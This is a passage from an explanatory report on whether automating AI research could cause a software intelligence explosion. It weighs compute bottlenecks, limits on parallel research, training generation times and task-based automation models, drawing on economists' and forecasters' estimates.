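The σ of 0.7 that sceptics borrowed from American manufacturing comes from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which used the figure, also reports that AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress of the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, each currently around three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI sees this as a sign that experiments matter but accepts that it does not show whether researchers could replace them. Compute and progress could also have grown together because investors put money into both.

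A commenter on Davidson's note about compute bottlenecks replied that the mix of inputs in AI has changed far more than it ever does in a factory. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the present boom, experiment compute grew about 100 million times. Research labour, after allowing for duplication and falling average quality, grew perhaps a hundredfold. If σ were 0.7 and the two inputs mattered equally today, 1 per cent more researchers in 2012 would have sped up research by only 0.003 per cent, which is hard to believe.

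Davidson accepted this as an argument against treating raw compute as the scarce input. It is a weaker argument against treating near-frontier experiments that way, because their number has changed much less. He guesses that effective labour has grown about tenfold in a decade. With σ at 0.7 and a constant number of experiments, research effort would have grown about fourfold over that decade, and experiments would gradually have become the scarcer input. That history is believable, so the argument doesn't rule out the formula when its input is near-frontier experiments.

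The commenter also imagined a company that has OpenAI's chips but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. Such a company would surely progress more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. The commenter argued that it would be a strange coincidence if better and faster researchers helped a great deal up to exactly today's human level and hardly at all beyond it. A sceptic could answer that slow researchers would leave chips idle, whereas today's researchers complain that they have too few chips. Davidson considers the thought experiment the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one.

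Davidson's own replies in the Forethought note are mostly about how labour could reduce the compute that experiments need. AI researchers could remove subtle bugs, choose more informative experiments and stop failing ones early. In the extreme case, which Davidson thinks came from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, an unlimited number of AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no chips for experiments at all. Nobody could do this in practice, so the example is only about the formula. A company can also improve the software around a finished model, which takes few large experiments. Davidson argues that it is enough for one route to better AI to avoid the bottleneck. But each route has its own limited supply of ideas, so one that needs little compute helps only until its good ideas run out.

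Davidson also objects that if the near-frontier argument were right, progress should have slowed, and it has not. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments near the size of the largest models than it could ten years ago. But the leading companies took a growing share of the world's compute over that decade, so the number each could run may not have fallen. A company that always spends half its training budget on 500 trials, each costing a thousandth of that budget, runs 500 trials whether the budget is $1 million or $100 million.

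### What researchers expect

Forethought asked its five interviewees about the scenario that Davidson and Houlden also use in their forecast, in which 30 fast-thinking copies replace each employee. Most said the main limit would be how long experiments take to run, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. The interviewees thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were.

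They disagreed most about how much better experiments could get. One said that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve on their choices. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that abundant AI labour could find more of these. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular use, takes little compute, so a larger workforce could do much more of it.

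We can't infer much about σ from their range of answers. Davidson and Houlden's parallelisation penalty reduces the 900-fold increase in labour to about 230-fold. With equal weights on labour and experiments, a twofold speed-up then implies a σ of 0.5 and a twentyfold speed-up a σ of about 1.1, so the answers fall on both sides of the threshold. The scenario was also more generous than one with a fixed stock of chips, because the company's compute kept growing at its recent rate and it had enough extra compute to run the copies without taking any from experiments.

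### How compute's share changes r

If σ is exactly 1, an explosion requires (1−a)r to exceed 1, so a, the weight on experiments, matters as much as r. If a company divides its research money sensibly, a should equal the share spent on compute. OpenAI's 2024 figures of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute put that share at 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, adding their stock awards and using a broader measure of research spending raises it to about 75 per cent. The middle of this range is about two-thirds, which cuts r to a third of its value if compute is fixed.

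If compute had a two-thirds weight and labour one-third, the central estimates of r from published papers in three AI subfields would fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63. The top of the range for language models would fall from 3.21 to just above 1. Davidson and Houlden allowed for the same effect by giving labour and compute equal weight. With a two-thirds weight on compute and the same β, their middle value of r would be 0.8 instead of 1.2.

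OpenAI's growth leads to a lower figure. In logarithmic terms, its compute spending has grown by about 1.3 a year, its staff by 0.85 and its software efficiency by about 1.1. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, research effort has grown by about 1.15 a year, so r is about 0.96 and (1−a)r is about 0.32. At these growth rates, (1−a)r would exceed 1 only if compute's share, a, were below 16 per cent. This calculation leaves out outside research that OpenAI learned from, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

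Dividing r by three is correct only if better software does not reduce the compute needed for experiments. Epoch AI raised the possibility that it does not when it published its estimates of r, and warned that a model with researchers as the only input would then overstate the case for an explosion. If software reduced the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers, r would need no correction. The truth could lie anywhere between these cases. With a two-thirds share and an r of 1.39, the average that Chan and colleagues use, progress would accelerate if each doubling of software efficiency raised the number of useful experiments by more than about 50 per cent.

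### Methods that pay off only at large scale

If most improvements worked equally well at every scale, small trials would be enough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do. An earlier study had estimated that training a language model of equal quality took 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known improvements of those years and measured how much compute each improvement saved.

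Most of the individual changes saved less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together saved a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding other people's estimates for improvements not included in these tests still gave a total saving of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

They found most of the missing progress in two changes whose value grows with the size of the training run. One was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach modest quality, and 29 times less to reach a higher quality. Extrapolating the trend gives a factor of 77 at the compute budgets of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023.

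The other was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised increasing model size faster than the amount of text. The later Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, increases both equally. The two rules do about equally well at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but by 2023 the newer one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

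Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful. Their two main examples differ in whether small experiments would have been enough for discovery. A small trial would have shown that the transformer was better, though not by how much. Small trials of the Kaplan rule gave misleading results, and a company that ran no larger experiments could have gone on using it.

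Forethought used figures from the same research to estimate how much efficiency would have improved for a developer who stayed at 10^18 calculations per training run. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved about 21,400-fold at companies' actual compute budgets, but it would have improved only about 155-fold for this developer. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, which is close to the 16 and 9 months that Davidson and Houlden took from image recognition. Since r is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, halving efficiency growth halves r. The cut for compute's share may already remove part of the same effect, so applying both cuts in full would probably count some of it twice.

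Scale may matter even more than these figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, halve the compute needed at any scale. Forethought cites estimates of a 7-fold saving at 10^22 calculations and, in another study, a 20-fold saving at 10^20, with the saving growing as training runs get larger.

The evidence is limited. The largest transformer in the scaling tests had 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 are extrapolated to training runs of about 10^22 calculations. The tests did not cover training data or the reinforcement learning that has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at larger scale but found no conclusive evidence.

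Scale-dependent methods could even help an explosion. Suppose a company builds a far larger data centre than anyone had before, then stops buying chips. Its compute would be fixed, but its AI researchers could look for better methods at a scale nobody had yet explored. Past progress at small scale would then be a poor guide to how many improvements they could find.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

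Company records are unlikely to settle whether experiments are a bottleneck, because compute, staff and software efficiency all rose together. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, leaves the full role of compute in research to future work. Whitfill and Wu plan to estimate σ with trials that would randomly assign how much compute each research team receives.

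Such a trial would need to give its groups very different amounts of compute. If two groups of teams had the same staff, time and task, but one had a hundredth of the compute, that group would make about 2 per cent as much progress as the other if σ is 0.5, 10 per cent if σ is 1 and 30 per cent if σ is 2, assuming equal weights and no parallelisation penalty. With a tenth of the compute, the figures would be 18, 32 and 43 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish in a small trial. Varying the number of researchers as well would give an estimate of the weight a, which nobody has measured directly.

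Someone would also have to train a very large AI model with the teams' best methods, and only a few companies have enough chips to do so. If methods from the group with less compute kept their advantage at that scale, small trials would be enough, and software progress would raise the number of useful experiments along with the number of researchers. If the advantage disappeared, the near-frontier version of the model would be much more credible.

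AI agents would make the rest of the trial cheaper, because an experimenter can run the same agents many times with different budgets. Teams of people would better match the historical estimates of r, but far fewer are available. Either kind of team would need time to adapt, because a laboratory that suddenly loses most of its chips will at first run its old experiments more slowly and may take months to learn which ones it can do without.

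## How much research can be done in parallel

Under the discovery equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), adding researchers always speeds up discovery if λ is above zero, and the pace of research has no upper limit. Suppose a laboratory's researchers would take a year to double software efficiency. With λ = 0.5, a workforce 2.8 billion times as large would work about 52,600 times as fast and finish in ten minutes. A lower λ would only raise the number of researchers needed.

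Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Phil Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, and the article summarises his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

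Some research steps depend on the results of others, which limits how much can be done in parallel. Suppose a better training method involves ten choices with ten options each, and the best option for each choice depends on the choices before it. A laboratory that settles one choice at a time needs ten rounds of ten trials, or 100 trials. If it settles two at a time, it needs five rounds of 100, or 500 trials. To finish in one round, it has to test every combination, which takes 10 billion trials. Extra researchers and chips can reduce the number of rounds, but each round saved eventually takes many more trials than the last.

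### A penalty and a ceiling

The parallelisation penalty λ does not capture this, because it is the same at every scale. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers always make progress ten times as fast, whether the laboratory grows from ten people to 1,000 or from a billion to 100 billion.

Trammell adds a second quantity, parallelisation technology, which covers whatever helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. At any moment, this technology limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. If P is that number, the proposal amounts to changing the discovery equation to

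dA/dt = δ min(L, P)^λ A^(1−β)

where min(L, P) is the smaller of the two. For a laboratory that goes from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, with λ at 0.5, a P of 100,000 would make discovery about seven times faster instead of 100 times, and the other 19.9 million researchers would add nothing. A shortage of experiment compute also puts a ceiling on research, but a company can raise that ceiling by buying chips. More chips of the same speed let it run more chains of experiments side by side without making any one chain shorter.

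The condition for an explosion changes too. If P grows at least as fast as the workforce, progress accelerates whenever r exceeds 1. If P grows more slowly than the workforce but still fast enough for an explosion, the explosion is more gradual. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress will not keep accelerating.

To quantify "fast enough", suppose each doubling of software efficiency multiplies P by 2^θ. Once P limits progress, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(θλ−β), so progress accelerates only if θ × r is greater than 1. With an r of 1.39, the average that Chan and colleagues use, θ has to be above 0.72, so each doubling of software efficiency would have to raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once by at least 65 per cent.

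An explosion therefore still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers, not of ways to organise them, so the historical record can't supply the missing figure. He doesn't estimate how fast P would grow or how long it would delay an explosion, and he writes that the question "has barely been studied". He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

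P might also start very high. AI researchers can begin with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects that switching from people to machines could bring a large one-off increase in P. If P were already 50 million on the first day, the ceiling would not matter until the workforce exceeded that number. Tests on teams of at most 16 agents reveal little about whether P is closer to a thousand or ten million.

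Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as improving the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. The experimenters would measure progress over a fixed period, find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and see how far that point shifts with better coordination tools. They would keep the period fixed because a longer one would mix the slowdown from crowding with the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find.

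His full paper also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT to see whether they work independently of one another. Different people could have found independent improvements at the same time, but people probably had to find them in order if each is valuable only in combination with earlier ones. The tests by Gundlach and colleagues are weak evidence for independence, since known improvements to language models saved less compute together than their separate effects predicted. But even if an improvement works without an earlier one, people might not have thought of it until they had found the earlier one.

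### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord's argument is about how long each turn of the loop takes, and it applies even if any number of researchers can work at once. Most models of an intelligence explosion reduce to Moravec's equation, dA/dt = kA^p. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, and if p is any higher, A grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite in finite time. In the population model, p equals 1 + λ − β.

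Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the family. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve but stays finite at every date. With dA/dt = A² and the same starting value, A becomes infinite after half a unit of time.

The two equations differ in how fast the doubling times shrink. With A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. With A log A, the doublings take about 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time, shrinking so slowly that their total grows without limit. Ord points out that if AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on, it would still be finite at every date, although someone watching might think that a singularity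 was coming.

The equation with A log A would describe research in which each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Ord accepts that this is a narrow possibility, since duplicated work or harder ideas could easily prevent this. He still thinks growth of this general kind is likely, because the loop moves in steps. An AI system helps to design its successor, which contributes nothing until it is ready. The time each step takes is the generation time.

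If the generation time is fixed, A stays finite, because only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date and each adds a finite improvement. The same is true if generations get shorter but never shorter than, say, a day. A can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If each generation takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into twice the length of the first. But if the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time has no limit and A never becomes infinite.

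A becomes infinite in a finite time if the generations get shorter fast enough, even if each one adds the same amount. Larger improvements can't make up for generations that shorten too slowly. Solomonoff's equations could reach infinity because he assumed that each doubling of computer speed also doubled the speed of the researchers working on the next doubling.

### A three-month generation

In the forecast by Chan and colleagues, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, but in their equation every discovery takes effect immediately. The table uses the same parameters but assumes that the AI workforce grows only when a new generation arrives, and that research done between generations goes into the next one. It shows software efficiency as a multiple of its level on the day of full automation.

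| Time since full automation | Discoveries take effect at once | New generation every month | New generation every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| 18 months | 1,900 | 66 | 18 |
| 24 months | Infinite since month 19 | 13,000 | 107 |
| Pace reaches ten times its starting level | Month 17 | Month 21 | Month 27 |

With a three-month generation, growth no longer becomes infinite, and the tenfold pace arrives ten months later. Growth would still be explosive in the ordinary sense, since software efficiency in the last column would reach about 290,000 times its starting level after three years. That figure is less believable than the earlier ones because it requires AI researchers to achieve an 18-fold improvement in the final three months using only the systems they had at the start of that period. A ceiling on how many of them can usefully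 work at once would matter most in those months.

Ord thinks it is quite plausible that each generation will improve A by a roughly constant factor once the generation time has reached its minimum. Growth would then be exponential but very fast. If every generation doubled software efficiency, it would rise 16-fold a year with three-month generations and about 4,000-fold with one-month generations. He expects growth to speed up while automation shortens the generations, then continue at a steady rate, and level off as software runs out of room for improvement.

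### What sets the generation time

Training the model takes up much of a generation. Each adjustment to the network's numbers starts from the result of the previous one, so part of the calculation has to happen in order. The largest runs can take three months or more. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020, and expected it to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027. A longer run would not be worthwhile, because a company that started later could use better methods and chips to overtake it.

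A simple calculation gives nearly the same limit. If methods and chips improve at a steady rate and each run uses whatever was available when it started, the best length for a run, in years, is one divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. Epoch AI estimates that software improves threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together, so the best length is 8.6 months. If software progress became ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about a month. Companies would have good reason to shorten their runs during an explosion, though they have been lengthening them.

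New models already come out much more often than every three months, but this is weak evidence of short generations. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI lists a new leader every three to eight weeks between November 2025 and June 2026. Three of OpenAI's leading models in that period came out four to eight weeks after its previous one. These gaps can be shorter than a generation because a company that starts a three-month training run every month can release a model every month, even though each model uses methods that are at least three months old.

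Experiments take time too. If a trial lasts a week and its result determines the next trial, a laboratory can run only 52 rounds a year, however many researchers it has. Many useful trials are much shorter, and some take only minutes. Ord describes improvement loops that take anywhere from decades, for developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, to seconds, for changing the software around a model. He expects the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if everything else about the AI stayed the same.

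### Improving a model without starting again

A company can also improve a model after its main training run, for example with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, OpenAI based o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and made 18 months of gains from further training alone.

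Those gains were large. Epoch AI scored GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at 129 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. In the 14 months before GPT-4o, OpenAI's best score had risen by less than three points. This is good evidence that AI can improve for a year or more without being held to the pace of long training runs from scratch. It is weaker evidence about an explosion, because much of the gain came from a new method, long step-by-step reasoning, which a laboratory can introduce only once. Further training also takes time and compute. Chan and colleagues count it as a potential workaround, but say it is unclear how far it can go.

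Training from scratch could also get faster. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that it describes as rough, starts from an estimate that software has to double about five times for the pace of software progress to double. A company normally uses better training methods to build a more capable model from the same compute, but it could instead use one doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time. Doubling the speed of the whole cycle would then take six doublings instead of five, so acceleration would take about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling was enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

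The note also simulates a company that automates its research suddenly, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. In one version, discoveries improve the AI researchers immediately. In the other, half of the compute goes to continual retraining, and the researchers improve only as that training accumulates. The next table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

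| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 per cent longer in the first calculation. The results differ because the first calculation assumes that, by the day of full automation, companies will have shortened their training runs as progress sped up, while the simulation assumes they will not. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to be complete within ten months unless runs become shorter first or improvements that need no retraining are large.

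Both calculations make optimistic assumptions about the limit. The simulation still reaches infinity because the AI improves a little every day, so there is no shortest generation. The 20 per cent figure depends on repeatedly halving the length of training runs, and Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if companies can't spread training over enough chips working in parallel. The model is still informative about the first year or two, and it suggests a delay of months rather than decades.

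### Thinking faster

The headcount treats 900 AI researchers who think at human speed as equal to 30 who think 30 times as fast. But the faster group has an advantage on work where each step depends on the last. One of its members can work through in a day a chain of reasoning that would take a person a month, and no number of researchers at human speed could do it that quickly.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue that automation would greatly speed up AI R&D. Their thought experiment is much like the one about a company with OpenAI's chips and slow-thinking staff. Their slow laboratory has the same total compute as today's leading laboratories, but fewer researchers and much less time to work.

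The comparison shows that thinking time has been valuable up to now. It is weaker evidence of how valuable the next thirtyfold increase would be, because faster thought doesn't make training runs or experiments finish sooner, and by Amdahl's law the time spent waiting for them limits the gain. The gain would be much larger if researchers also used their extra thinking time to design shorter experiments, or judged results well enough to skip some rounds. Trammell expects AI researchers to improve their judgement much more quickly than people can, and a ceiling on the number of researchers would not limit that.

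Current systems are also further from a thirtyfold advantage than they may seem. The copies that Eth and Davidson described in 2025 produced about ten words a second, only about 1.6 times the human thinking speed that Epoch AI uses. Because they work day and night, each produces about seven times as many words in a week as a person working 40 hours. Adding copies would not raise that figure, which depends on how fast the chips and software can run a single copy.

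### A few years and the limit

The population model loses little if AI capability never becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to, and proponents mostly want to know whether AI could make many years of progress in one or two. Over that period, a generation time of months slows the loop but doesn't stop it, and the delay matters most in the fastest scenarios. Retraining made little difference to Davidson and Houlden's forecast because most of the forecast progress comes from the jump on the first day.

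That jump depends heavily on how many researchers can usefully work at once. A company could have millions of AI researchers before it had trained a single new generation, and the unmodified equation would count all of them as useful. If only 100,000 were, the forecast for the first year would be very different, even with an r well above 1 and very short generations. A low limit on useful researchers would therefore undermine the forecasts more than a three-month training run would.

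A lower ceiling would not necessarily make progress manageable. Ord points out that if automation made research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Measurements of capability over a limited period cannot show whether growth is heading for a singularity, but the generation time gives some idea of how much faster the loop could still become.

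## Research that still needs people or new data

The headcount model applies only once AI systems can do every task in AI research. Until then, AI does some of a laboratory's tasks cheaply and in enormous quantities, while the staff do the rest at human speed. If a few tasks can never be automated, this division of work is permanent. Economists have a model of this situation, first built to explain how machines changed farming and manufacturing.

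### The tasks left to people

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply that model to research itself. They treat research as a long list of tasks, such as finding data, solving equations and running experiments, each done by either a machine or people. The headcount model uses Charles Jones's discovery equation.

The tasks are complements, with σ below 1, so plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. Aghion and colleagues took this idea from the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Similarly, if AI wrote a laboratory's code for almost nothing, most of the laboratory's costs would come from work that AI cannot do. Aghion and colleagues consider σ below 1 the natural case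 because, with σ above 1, researchers would no longer be necessary and buying more machines would make growth explode even without further automation.

Suppose a laboratory has H people, has unlimited AI labour for the tasks AI can do, and must leave a share s of the tasks to its staff. Its research effort cannot exceed

R = H / s^(1/(1−σ))

People who used to do the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones, which by itself multiplies effort by 1/s. The abundant output of the automated tasks multiplies it by another 1/s^(σ/(1−σ)). The table gives the ceiling on effort with and without the move, as a multiple of the effort when people did every task.

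| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.3, staff stay | σ = 0.3, staff move | σ = 0.5, staff stay | σ = 0.5, staff move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

The column where staff stay and σ is 0.5 follows Amdahl's law. With 1 per cent of the work left to people, reassigning the staff to that work raises the limit from a hundredfold to 10,000-fold. A real laboratory would fall between the two, because an engineer whose coding is now done by AI may not be good at choosing research directions.

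A one-off step in automation raises research effort once, but ideas keep getting harder to find and growth slows again. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the ceiling on research effort keeps rising. With σ at 0.5 and a fifth of the remaining tasks automated each year, effort could rise by 56 per cent a year with no new employees. Aghion and colleagues show that this raises the long-run growth rate, because a fixed number of people concentrate on ever fewer tasks. Growth would accelerate only if the fraction automated each year also rose.

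### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the remaining tasks "weak links" and ask how much automation has contributed to American growth. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and people went on improving at their actual rates, 87 per cent of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain comes from giving machines new tasks, and little from improving them at a fixed set of tasks. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks each industry automated and when, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

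They then simulate a future in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If all machines improved as fast as those in the computer industry, and people could eventually hand over every task, income would become infinite by about 2060. If 3 per cent of tasks were reserved for people, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve, which is half a per cent a year in the simulation.

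In the slower simulation, the paths with and without a permanent 3 per cent look the same for 75 years, so past growth cannot show which path an economy is on. The same could be true of a laboratory whose progress looks smooth until it reaches the tasks that AI cannot do.

Jones and Tonetti give nursing a confused patient through the night and rewiring an old house as examples of work likely to stay human for decades. AI research has no tasks quite like these, so it is easier to automate than the economy as a whole. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the model to research alone. In his main example, machines do half the tasks and take a third of the budget, and σ is 0.5. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times faster. If AI could improve only half of those tasks, while microscopes,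 buildings and the like stayed as they are, research would go 1.44 times faster.

Widening the range of tasks AI can do matters far more. If infinitely good AI also took over a quarter of what people now do, research could go four times faster, and if it took over 90 per cent, 225 times faster. For a tenfold gain, which Benjamin Jones uses to define "transformative" AI, even infinitely good AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks. AI that took over more than half could be less capable, and at 80 per cent it would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. These figures assume a given budget that the laboratory can divide freely between people and machines at fixed prices, so they somewhat overstate the gains for a laboratory that cannot buy more chips.

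His value for σ comes partly from a study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They concluded that σ was below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But the study compared teams made up of different people, and a machine may combine with a person differently than a colleague would. He also argues from experience. Inverting the matrix behind one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones (2026) makes the same point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, since people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

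The matrix example is weaker evidence about σ than it seems. If calculation were 5 per cent of an economist's work, a millionfold speed-up would only double the pace of research even if σ were 1. The example is good evidence that perfecting one small task does little, but AI is taking over many tasks at once.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the task model to separate two ways in which better AI speeds up research. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the tasks AI can already do, which multiplies the number of AI researchers. Capability gains let AI do new tasks. The ordinary headcount model can't represent capability gains, because it assumes that enough first-year students could replace an outstanding researcher.

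Chips and human staff are both fixed. Discovery follows the usual equation, with research effort R in place of L:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

λ is still the parallelisation penalty and β the difficulty of ideas, but A now stands for the general level of AI technology. The exponents η and μ are new. When A rises by 1 per cent, AI does η per cent more work per unit of inference compute, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. If μ is 0.5, for instance, a fourfold rise in A halves that share. The elasticity σ, again below 1, measures how easily one research task can replace another.

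If the laboratory were never short of people, R would grow in proportion to A^η. The growth rate of A would then change in proportion to A^(λη−β). If it were never short of AI labour, R would sit at the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks, which rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). The growth rate would change in proportion to A^(λμ/(1−σ)−β). In the long run the slower of the two governs, so progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

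λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Tadepalli calls the left sides the efficiency returns and the capability returns. When η equals 1, the first condition is the same as the headcount model's r > 1.

Gains in AI capability and gains in efficiency can't make up for each other. A laboratory might have 1,000 staff and enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but the laboratory never has more than 11,000 researchers' worth of effort while new ideas keep getting harder to find. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory may end up with a billion AI researchers waiting for decisions from the same 1,000 people.

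In this model, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. An explosion can still happen, because the tasks that hold research back keep getting fewer. This depends on μ staying constant. If 3 or 5 per cent of tasks stayed human for ever, as in two of the cases that Jones and Tonetti consider, μ would fall to zero and the explosion would hit a ceiling, though possibly a very high one. At the σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, 5 per cent of human tasks would limit research effort to about 2,200 times what people alone could manage, if the staff could move to those tasks.

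### Measuring how fast the human share shrinks

The efficiency returns are simple to estimate. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff at the leading laboratories gives 1.07, which is very close to the threshold. The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research or knows which of them AI can do.

Tadepalli avoids this problem by using METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. He assumes that a system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He uses the times people took on the 96 tasks in METR's tests to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. By this estimate, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do each time the horizon doubles.

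On the version of the test that Tadepalli uses, horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards. According to an earlier analysis, 46 per cent of this growth came from better software and the rest from more compute. With chips fixed, only the software growth would remain, and people's share of research would fall by about two-thirds a year. Allowing for σ and the growth of research staff, this gives capability returns of 3.45.

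Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, with these results.

| | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Median of the simulations | 1.07 | 2.01 |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

In 49 per cent of the simulations, both returns exceed 1 and an explosion follows. Only the capability return exceeds 1 in another 37 per cent, only the efficiency return in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. He is more confident that the efficiency return is the lower of the two, as it was in 80 per cent of the simulations.

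Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest, 0.09 a year in logarithmic terms, counts only methods that work equally well at any scale, and using it would give efficiency returns of about 0.1. Tadepalli also argues that, at his central estimate, a government policy that lowered the efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would be enough to prevent an explosion, while one aimed at capability would need a much larger reduction.

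The capability estimate is also weakly supported. METR chose test tasks that it could set and score, so their lengths may not match those of the tasks researchers spend their time on. If researchers' work includes many more long tasks, each doubling of the horizon might automate only 30 per cent of the remaining work. If σ were also zero, the capability returns would be about 0.5.

The model leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli stresses, and this is its largest omission. Suppose experiments have two-thirds of the weight in research, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between experiments and labour is 1, and better software does not reduce the compute that experiments need. Then both returns fall to a third of their value, to 1.15 for capability and 0.36 for efficiency. The model also treats AI with better research judgement than any person as only an efficiency gain on that task, so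 it may miss one way an explosion could start.

### Whether automation can outrun the limit

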